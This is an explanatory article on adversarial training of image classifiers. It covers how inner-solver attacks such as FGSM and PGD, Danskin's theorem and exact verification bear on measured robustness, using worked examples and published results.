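# How the choice of attack used in training affects adversarial robustness

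## What is the inner solver in adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine learning models, especially image classifiers, harder to fool. In ordinary training, an optimiser adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that grows as the model's answers on labelled examples get worse. In adversarial training, a second algorithm, called the inner solver, makes small changes to the examples before each adjustment to raise the loss. The optimiser then fits the weights to the changed examples. The inner solver usually finds a harmful change but not the most harmful one, and this affects both the trained model and its test score.

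### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made deep networks misclassify images they had previously classified correctly by changing them so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. They called the changed images adversarial examples. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, a network still labelled 51% of images correctly after heavy random noise had made them hardly readable. When an optimiser chose the changes, about a sixteenth of that spread was enough to bring accuracy to zero.

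Measuring resistance to such changes requires a limit on their size. This limit is the perturbation budget, written ε, and it needs a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker with an ℓ1 budget can use all of it on a few pixels, while one with an ℓ∞ budget can alter every pixel a little.

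Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, giving 3,072 numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An 8-bit image file stores each number as one of 256 levels, so the budget lets the attacker change each number by up to eight levels.

Budgets in different norms are hard to compare directly. A change that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the same images. But the two budgets are similar relative to the distance between classes. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that the smallest distance between differently labelled images in a CIFAR-10 sample is 0.27 in ℓ∞ and 3.61 in ℓ2, so the budgets are roughly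 12% and 14% of those distances.

The 8/255 setting became standard largely because of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who trained CIFAR-10 networks at this budget in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and invited other researchers to break them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then adopted the same budget for a public leaderboard in *RobustBench*. Bunzel (2026) surveyed 186 models from that leaderboard in *VanillaBench*, and 98 of them were from the 8/255 track.

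Results consist of clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack is usually AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's ℓ∞ list has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

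*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early argument for small budgets. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than one level, so a classifier has no reason to react to changes below that. A budget of 8/255 allows changes of eight levels, well past this limit, so the case for it rests on the weaker assumption that the correct label stays the same. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) lends this assumption some support. It found that the closest training images from different classes are 0.21 apart, nearly seven times the budget. The regions an attacker can reach from training images of different classes therefore do not overlap, so a classifier that gets all of those regions right can exist.

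But a region can stay clear of other photographs and still contain images that a person would label differently. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people images that AutoAttack had altered at this budget. They estimated human accuracy at around 90%, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their labels. The study was small, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the budget is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors spot the attacked images almost perfectly. That objection matters a good deal for deploying a classifier, but less for comparing inner solvers, which mainly requires everyone to use the same setting.

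### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put attack and training into a single formula. For N images x with labels y, a model with weights θ and a loss L, adversarial training looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The maximum on the right is the inner problem, which is to find the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer update handles the minimum on the left by keeping the changed images fixed and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on them. Training alternates between the two, one batch of images at a time. When ε is zero, the inner problem disappears and the formula describes ordinary training.

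This objective is appealing because it comes with a guarantee that if the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed change can make the model misclassify it, whatever method an attacker uses. This guarantee holds only for the exact maximum, which nobody can compute in reasonable time for a large network, so practitioners use an approximate solver instead. Nine years later, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) still states the objective in this form and names the same two approximations, FGSM and PGD.

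### FGSM and PGD

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples, but their optimiser was too expensive to run throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers in the image, the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate. It adds ε to the number if the rate is positive and subtracts ε if the rate is negative. It then clips every value to between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image.

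The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes little enough computation to use in training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images, and the error rate under FGSM on handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested the network with the same attack it had trained on, so the result doesn't show how it would perform against stronger attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM for speed; it was not meant to be a thorough search.

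The projected gradient attack, PGD, takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each. With step size α and a projection Π back into the allowed region, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

PGD-K, the version with K steps, runs as follows:

1. Add a random change within the budget to the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
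3. Move every number in the image by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project. Under the ℓ∞ norm this means cutting any total change larger than ε back to ε, then clipping the image to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete, and pass the result to the outer update.

With a budget of eight levels, the attack can lower a pixel value of 250 by the full eight but raise it by only five, because the maximum is 255.

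Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of two pixel levels each. Bartoldson and colleagues use the same step size and describe ten steps as common practice. The allowed range for a pixel value is sixteen levels wide, so ten steps can cross it, while seven cover at most fourteen levels. The solver begins at a random point, which differs each time an image is reused in training.

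FGSM and PGD are both first-order attacks, meaning they use only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. Both assume the attacker knows the model's weights.

A better search takes more computing time. Each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Ordinary training does this once per batch, to update the weights. FGSM training does it twice, once for the attack and once for the weights (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020, *Fast is better than free*). PGD-K training does it K + 1 times, or eight times with seven steps and eleven with ten. In practice, the multiple is a little lower. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists 780 minutes for ordinary training of a CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for PGD-7, a factor of 6.9. Bartoldson and colleagues put a ten-step iteration at nine times the computation of an ordinary one rather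 than eleven, presumably because an attack step doesn't need gradients of the weights.

### Where one step is enough

For one kind of loss FGSM solves the inner problem exactly. Suppose the loss is a straight-line function of the input, so that

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j$$

where g is the gradient and j runs over the numbers in the image. The ℓ∞ budget limits each δⱼ separately, so the solver can maximise each term of the sum without regard to the others. The best choice is δⱼ = ε where gⱼ is positive and δⱼ = −ε where it is negative, which is the FGSM step. The loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, and no allowed change does better. (Under an ℓ2 budget the best step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε.)

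Logistic regression, a simple two-class model, fits this case because its loss always rises as a linear score moves towards the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed with FGSM at ε = 0.25.

The same sum shows why tiny changes to the input can raise the loss so much. Suppose all 3,072 gradients have magnitude 0.02. An FGSM step at 8/255 then raises a linear loss by about 1.9, although each input value contributes less than 0.0007. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the loss typically changes by about 0.035.

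### Where one step fails

Neural networks are not linear, and over a distance of ε the slope can change a good deal. One input dimension is enough to see the consequence. Let a change δ raise the loss by

$$4\delta - 40\delta^2, \qquad |\delta| \le 0.1$$

The slope at the starting point is 4, so FGSM moves right by the full budget, to δ = 0.1. The increase there is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, because the step was in the correct direction but went past the peak. If we instead take two steps of 0.025, the slope after the first is still positive, at 2, so the second goes the same way and reaches δ = 0.05. The slope there is zero and the increase is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, the largest the budget allows.

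| Solver, starting from δ = 0 | Points reached | Final increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Two steps of 0.025 | 0.025, then 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Two steps of 0.04 | 0.04, then 0.08 | 0.064 |

The last row shows why the number of steps alone is not enough to judge a solver. With a step size of 0.04, the solver overshoots the peak, and further steps would alternate between 0.04 and 0.08 without ever landing on it. The example is also easy for gradient methods because it has only one peak. The loss of a real network can have many, and a solver that has climbed one of them cannot detect whether a higher one lies elsewhere in the budget.

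### Why an attack gives only a bound

Whatever allowed change the solver returns, call it δ̂, the true maximum is at least as high:

$$L(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Every attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but an attack can also fail when a harmful change exists, so the share of images that survive is at least as large as the share on which the model is truly robust. Suppose the model's answer in the curved example flips once the loss has risen by 0.08. Every δ between about 0.028 and 0.072 then flips the answer. FGSM lands at 0.1, outside that range, so a tester who relied on it would count the image as robust.

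The gap also appears on real networks. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3% and measured 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Its true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, but the tests don't establish how much lower it is. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so it is impractical for large ones.

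The solver therefore matters in both training and testing. In training, it determines which points the outer update uses. In the curved example, a model trained on FGSM's answer sees the image only at δ = 0.1, where the loss is no higher than on the clean image, and never at the peak, δ = 0.05. With one-step solvers, this can lead to a complete loss of robustness to stronger attacks, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. In testing, the solver determines how many of the model's errors are found. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) warns that solutions short of the maximum can make the result too optimistic. Using the same weak solver for both is worst, because the test then misses the same changes that training left out.

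## Does training still work when the inner problem is solved badly?

Each weight update treats the attacked images as fixed, even though the worst allowed change to each image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the solver finds the exact maximum of the loss and only one change reaches it. Practical solvers guarantee neither condition, and without these guarantees an update can fail to reduce the worst-case loss or even raise it. Adversarial training still produces fairly robust networks, and theory only partly explains why.

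### Danskin's theorem

For a single image x with label y, write the worst-case loss as

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The theorem requires the set of allowed changes to be closed and bounded, which the perturbation budget guarantees. It also requires the loss to have a gradient in θ for every allowed δ, and this gradient must vary continuously with θ and δ. If exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

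$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst allowed change, δ*, with δ* held fixed. The shift in δ* drops out because δ* already maximizes the loss over the allowed changes, so moving it slightly does not increase the loss to first order. For example, suppose L = θδ − δ²/2, with θ and δ both between −1 and 1. The maximum over δ is at δ* = θ, where the loss is θ²/2. Differentiating θ²/2 gives θ, and differentiating L with respect to θ with δ held fixed at δ* gives δ*, which equals θ.

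When several changes tie for the maximum, φ can have a kink and no gradient. The theorem then gives the slope of φ in any chosen direction h:

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta^*(\theta)} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here Δ*(θ) is the set of all exact maximisers. If the slope is negative, a small enough step along h lowers the worst-case loss. To do this, the step must lower the loss at every maximiser in the set.

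### Where neural networks break the assumptions

Neural networks depart from the theorem in several ways:

- **Kinks in the loss.** Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers. Both have points where the slope jumps.
- **Approximate maximisers.** PGD may return only a local maximum, or stop short of one.
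- **Several maximisers.** Different changes to the same image can raise the loss equally, or almost equally.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged the first two problems. They argued that the kinks make up a negligible share of all possible weights, so training should never land exactly on one. Liang and colleagues used a more general version of the theorem, which replaces the gradient with a set containing every weighted average of the gradients at the exact maximisers. It allows some kinks but not downward ones, such as the peak of −|θ|, which ReLU networks can also produce. It still needs at least one exact maximiser.

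For approximate maximisers, Mądry and colleagues proposed considering only a smaller region of the budget in which the solver's local maximum is the highest point. Danskin's theorem then applies within that region, and the update lowers the worst-case loss there. The guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the budget. Suppose an image has two harmful changes, with losses 1 + θ and 0.9 − θ, and the current weight is θ = 0. A solver that finds only the second produces an update that increases θ. If θ rises to 0.1, the second loss falls to 0.8, but the first, which is the worst case, rises to 1.1. A later attack may find the first change, and training can then lower θ again. If the solver keeps missing it, training keeps increasing θ and the worst-case loss.

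### How a poor maximiser can stall training

Liang and colleagues give a small example in which the solver's answer decides whether training moves at all. The task is to minimise over θ

$$g(\theta) = \max_{-1 \le x' \le 1} \; \max(\theta x', 0)^2$$

This is a one-layer network with a single weight θ, a ReLU unit and a squared loss. Its only training example has input 0 and target 0, and the attacker may move the input anywhere between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is θ², so the best weight is 0.

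Start from θ = 1. The loss at an attacked input x' is then x'² if x' is positive and 0 otherwise, so the exact maximiser is x' = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is 2θx'² for positive x'. The update therefore depends heavily on which point the solver returns, as the table shows for a learning rate of 0.1:

| Point the solver returns | Gradient in θ | θ after one update | Worst-case loss after the update |
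|---|---|---|---|
| x' = 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| x' = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| x' = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the solver returns the same point x' every time, ten updates reduce the worst-case loss to about 0.01 with x' = 1 and to about 0.36 with x' = 0.5. With x' = 0, training makes no progress. The squaring removes the ReLU's kink, so only the choice of attacked input can cause this failure.

A gradient solver can easily return x' = 0, because the loss is flat there. FGSM computes a slope of zero at the clean input, so it doesn't move. PGD is more likely to succeed because it starts at a random point. From a positive starting point it climbs to 1, but from a negative one it doesn't move, because the loss is zero everywhere nearby. If PGD draws a new starting point for each update, about half of the updates make progress, so training is slower but still reaches a low loss.

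The example also suggests how much error an update can tolerate. Let v be the weight gradient at a unique exact maximiser and v + e the weight gradient at the point the solver returns. A small step against v + e still lowers the worst-case loss if e is shorter than v. In the example, v is 2. The error is 1.5 at x' = 0.5, so the step still makes some progress, but it is 2 at x' = 0, so the step makes none. When gradients vary smoothly with the input, a solver that gets close enough to the true maximiser will keep e shorter than v. A solver that reaches a different local maximum may not, even if the loss there is nearly as high, because the weight gradient at a distant point can be quite different.

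### When several changes tie

Even when the inner problem is solved exactly, a training step can raise the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which stepping against the gradient at an exact maximiser can raise this loss at any learning rate. This disproves a corollary that Mądry and colleagues derived from Danskin's theorem, which said that such a step lowers the loss at any exact maximiser where the gradient isn't zero.

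Cevher, one of their co-authors, teaches a very short version in *Mathematics of Data* (2023). The attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1 to maximise θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so according to the corollary, a step to the left would lower the loss. But |θ| is already at its minimum, so a step in either direction raises it.

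In that case no direction leads down, so one might blame the starting point. An example with two weights rules this out:

$$g(\theta) = \theta_1 + 3|\theta_2| = \max_{-1 \le s \le 1} \left(\theta_1 + 3s\theta_2\right)$$

Here s is the attacker's choice. At θ = (1, 0) the worst-case loss is 1 and every s attains it, with gradient (1, 3s). Suppose the solver returns s = 1. With learning rate η, the update moves the weights to (1 − η, −3η), and the worst-case loss becomes

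$$1 - \eta + 9\eta = 1 + 8\eta$$

This is higher than before for every positive η. If the solver returns s = 0 instead, the gradient is (1, 0) and the loss falls to 1 − η. Only values of s between −1/9 and 1/9 give a step that lowers the loss, so a solver that picked s uniformly at random would fail to lower it eight times out of nine.

The original proof contains a subtle mistake. Mądry and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. This is true of a smooth function, because its slope changes sign when the direction reverses, but at a kink the loss can rise in both directions.

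An exact tie is unlikely at any given set of network weights, but near-ties also cause trouble. If θ₂ is 0.001 in the example above, s = 1 is the only maximiser and Danskin's theorem applies in full, yet the update lowers the loss only if η is below 0.00075. Minimising a maximum also tends to push the weights towards near-ties, because lowering the highest peak brings it level with the next one.

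In neural networks, it seems common for different perturbations of an image to have nearly the same loss. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher compares attacks on the same image from different starting points. The perturbations they find are far apart, but their losses are similar and far above the clean loss.

### Searching for a direction that goes down

Latorre and colleagues proposed a method called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi, which uses several maximisers for each update. It runs roughly as follows:

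1. Run the attack several times to collect different high-loss changes.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at each one.
3. Find the weighted average of these gradients that has the smallest length, using non-negative weights that sum to 1.
4. Move the network's weights against that average.

If the collection contains all the tied maximisers and the shortest average isn't zero, the step lowers the loss at each of them. In the two-weight example, suppose the attacks return s = 1 and s = −1, with gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their shortest average is (1, 0), which points in the right direction even though neither gradient does on its own. The drawback is the extra computation, since each additional maximiser requires its own attack and its own gradient with respect to the weights.

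On a synthetic problem, DDi found better update directions than PGD. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose faster early in training with DDi and that training was more stable. These gains came from networks the theory covers, which have smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common technique that rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the current batch). PGD still did better in networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, the kind people usually train, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

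A later test on text classifiers gives another reason for caution. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trained models to classify film reviews and attacked them by altering the text. DDi appeared to triple accuracy under one attack, but the trained model was so overconfident that its probabilities barely changed when the text did, which gave the attack little guidance. The researchers then divided the model's scores by a constant to bring its confidence into a sensible range. When they ran the attack on this rescaled version and tested the resulting texts on the original model, almost all of the gain disappeared.

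| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy when the attack uses rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82% | not applied |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| DDi | 56.54% | 18.36% |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.02% | 17.73% |

Ordinary training with gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradients, also produced a large false gain in measured robustness, so the effect doesn't require better descent directions. This test shows that a rise in measured robustness is weak evidence for a better outer update, but it used text rather than images, so it doesn't overturn the CIFAR-10 results.

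### What a falling training loss shows

Mądry and colleagues defended their method mainly on practical grounds. When they trained against PGD, the loss on the attacked training images fell steadily, with sharp drops when they reduced the learning rate. They took this as evidence that the updates were solving the min-max problem even though the theorem's assumptions didn't hold. Cevher, who presents the corollary as false, also remarks that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly says that the theorem doesn't strictly apply but that training works well empirically, at least against the kind of change used in training.

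The two-weight example suggests why an update that raises the loss may do little harm. After the bad update to (1 − η, −3η), the unique maximiser is s = −1, with gradient (1, −3). The next update moves the weights to (1 − 2η, 0), where the loss is 1 − 2η. This update lowers the loss by more than the first raised it. Random starting points can help in a similar way, because the gradients for different values of s average to (1, 0).

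A more general argument applies when the loss is convex in the weights, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the convex version of Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at any one maximiser is a valid subgradient. A small step against a subgradient may raise the loss, but it always brings the weights closer to every point where the loss is lower. Subgradient methods can therefore converge even if the loss doesn't fall at every step. The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its weights, so this argument explains the behaviour of the example better than it explains real training.

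The falling loss curve shows that the updates work against PGD, the solver used in training. PGD computes new attacks against the current weights at each update, so the network can't lower this loss just by memorising a fixed set of attacked images. But this loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It can fall because the worst-case loss has fallen or because PGD has become worse at finding the worst case.

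Results from the same paper show how large the difference can be. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network against FGSM and against PGD:

| Attack used in training | Average loss on attacked training images | Test accuracy under FGSM | Test accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0056 | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 0.0218 | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network reached a lower loss against its own training attack than the PGD-trained network did against its own, but 20-step PGD fooled it on every test image. The PGD-trained network was far more robust to PGD, but its training loss was also a poor guide to its performance on new images. Its loss of 0.0218 corresponds to a typical probability of about 98% for the correct class on attacked training images, while its accuracy on attacked test images was less than half that.

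### Guarantees for an approximate solver

Researchers later tried to prove that training works with the solver used in practice. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, proved such a result for two-layer networks by using a different loss for the attack than for training the weights.

Let z be a two-class model's score for the correct label, so a negative z means a wrong answer. The usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^−z), is nearly flat when the model is confidently right. At z = 5 its slope is about −0.007, so an attack that follows the gradient barely moves. Mianjy and Arora reflect the training loss about the origin, which for the logistic loss gives −log(1 + e^z). Its slope at z = 5 is about −0.993 and becomes small only once the model is clearly wrong. The reflected loss is also a lower bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong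 answer and 0 for a right one, so raising it pushes the model towards a mistake.

With this change, they prove that the inner PGD attack converges. They also bound the number of iterations that the full training process needs, for networks of any width and any starting weights. The change matters for attacks that use the size of the gradient. A PGD attack that uses only the gradient's sign, like the one Mądry and colleagues ran, would take the same steps with either loss in this two-class setting, because both losses rise as z falls. The bound on the full training process assumes that a single flat boundary can separate the two classes, which makes the problem much easier than classifying CIFAR-10 photographs.

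## How close do gradient attacks come to the true worst case?

PGD usually finds a perturbation that causes a misclassification when one exists. In five tests on small networks where researchers could determine exactly whether one existed, PGD failed on 11% to 43% of the correctly classified images that were vulnerable. The share it missed grew with the perturbation budget. This exact check is usually infeasible for large networks, so most of the evidence there comes from comparing attacks with one another.

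### Restarting PGD from many points

Mądry and colleagues explored the inner problem using five test images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed region around each image, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for an image were close together, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although they were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

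However, the runs ended about as far apart as random points in the region, and the changes were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss landscape therefore seems to have many separate peaks of similar height, so it should matter little which one PGD reaches.

From this they conjectured that no first-order attack will find much higher peaks than PGD does. If they are right, a network that resists PGD also resists other first-order attacks. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks could exist where gradient methods rarely reach.

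Random restarts are a weak test for such peaks. PGD reaches a peak only if it starts at a point from which the gradients lead to it. If those points fill one part in 100,000 of the allowed region, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 restarts will all miss the peak. The points could easily fill far less, since a box 1% narrower than the allowed region in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions has only about four parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume.

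Results on the full MNIST test set show that the starting point does matter for some images. Mądry and colleagues trained this network with PGD-40 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3:

| Attack | Random starts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

Running the 40-step attack from twenty starting points instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. This drop is compatible with the loss having peaks of similar height, because a small difference in height can decide whether the attack succeeds when an image's peaks are close to the loss at which the model's prediction changes.

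Mądry and colleagues also released an MNIST network as a public challenge. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) lists a robust accuracy of 89.62% under PGD and 88.0% under the best attack with full access to the network. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 88.25%. Eight years of further attacks therefore beat PGD on this network, but by less than two percentage points.

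### Checking attacks against exact answers

An exact method either finds a harmful change or proves that none exists. This is possible for ReLU networks because each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once we fix which of the two every unit does, the whole network is linear. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the search as an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's input x lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. Its output y then satisfies

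$$y \ge x,\quad y \ge 0,\quad y \le u\,a,\quad y \le x - l(1-a),\quad a \in \{0,1\}$$

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver searches over the values of a for all units, ruling out whole groups of combinations at once. If no allowed change to the image can flip the sign of a unit's input, that unit needs no a. The running time therefore depends more on the number of units that need an a than on the size of the network, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of those units.

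Tjeng and colleagues compared this method with PGD on MNIST networks. In the tests below, the solver determined whether each test image could be attacked successfully, so the exact error rate is known. Most of these networks used certified training, which minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss on attacked examples.

| Network | ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Attackable images PGD missed |
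|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Fully connected, PGD training | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

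The last column leaves out images the network gets wrong without any attack. At the smallest budget, PGD overstates robust accuracy by only 0.27 to 0.71 percentage points, because few images can be attacked successfully. At ε = 0.4, it overstates robust accuracy by almost ten points.

These gaps may not carry over to typical adversarially trained networks. Only one of the five networks was trained with PGD, and it has just 400 ReLU units. When Tjeng and colleagues trained the 4,804-unit convolutional architecture against PGD, the solver couldn't finish every image within its limit of 20 minutes per image. PGD gave an error of 4.10%, while the true error is between 4.21% and 7.21%. This network had about 546 undecided units per image, compared with 121 for the certified network at the same budget, and the solver took nearly forty times as long.

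The largest network checked has 107,496 units and was tested on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. PGD gave an error of 76.52%, while the true worst-case error is between 77.29% and 77.60%. But this network is unusual, because certified training left fewer than 2,000 of its units undecided and it classifies only 27% of clean images correctly.

PGD tends to fail on images whose nearest harmful change lies close to the edge of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD once per image and grouped the images by the exact distance to that change. PGD nearly always succeeded at small distances, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. This is likely because harmful changes then fill only a small part of the allowed region, so few starting points lead to one. Training could therefore make a network appear robust without being so, by pushing harmful changes out to just inside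 the edge of the budget, where PGD often misses them.

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared the changes found by a gradient attack with the smallest changes possible. The Carlini–Wagner attack looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and an exact solver called Reluplex then searched for a smaller one. The tests used ten MNIST images, with nine wrong labels for each, and a network with three layers of 24 hidden units. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on an ordinary network and 81 on an adversarially trained one. In the finished cases for each network, the attack's changes were on average within about 12% of the smallest possible size.

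Carlini and colleagues took this as support for the conjecture that first-order attacks are nearly as good as any. But in many cases the smallest harmful change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. Gradient descent had first moved away from the smallest change and then settled in a worse local minimum. Adding random steps barely helped, but a small step towards the smallest change was enough for gradient descent to find it. This suggests that the gradients were usable and the attack missed the smallest change because of where it started.

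If an attack overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example, this changes the result at a fixed budget ε only when the true distance is within ε and the estimate is above it. For example, an attack that overstates every distance by 12% misjudges only the images whose true distance is between about 0.89ε and ε. Combining attacks also reduces the error. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) reports that, on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the shortest distance found by any of seven attacks was on average only 2.04% to 4.65% too large.

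Modern verifiers, programs that try to prove a network robust, also use PGD. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes one that starts with PGD and then computes bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the allowed region into smaller parts and attacks each again. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) ran this verifier on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, and every harmful change it found came from the initial PGD attack. This is encouraging for PGD on much larger networks, but the verifier left some cases undecided, and any harmful changes that PGD missed would be among them.

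### Step sizes and optimisers

PGD sometimes misses harmful changes because it is poorly tuned. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an MNIST digit that a network still classified as an eight after the worst change PGD found at ε = 0.1. An exact solver found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a two. This change lay near a corner of the allowed region, and PGD with a fixed step size bounced between the edges without reaching it.

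Shrinking the steps can fix this. In the curved example from the first section, a fixed step of 0.04 kept jumping over the peak at δ = 0.05. If we halve the step each time, the attack moves to 0.04, then 0.06, then 0.05, and stops at the peak. The first step must still be large enough to cross the region. In 100-step tests across different budgets, Mądry and colleagues used a fixed step of 2.5ε/100, which allows a total movement of 2.5ε in a region 2ε wide.

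Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They pooled the smallest harmful change that any attack found for each image and scored every attack against this pooled result over a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, the results were:

| Attack | Score against the pooled best |
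|---|---|
| APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn | 97.6% |
| APGD | 97.5% |
| Basic iterative method (PGD from the clean image) | 94.6% |
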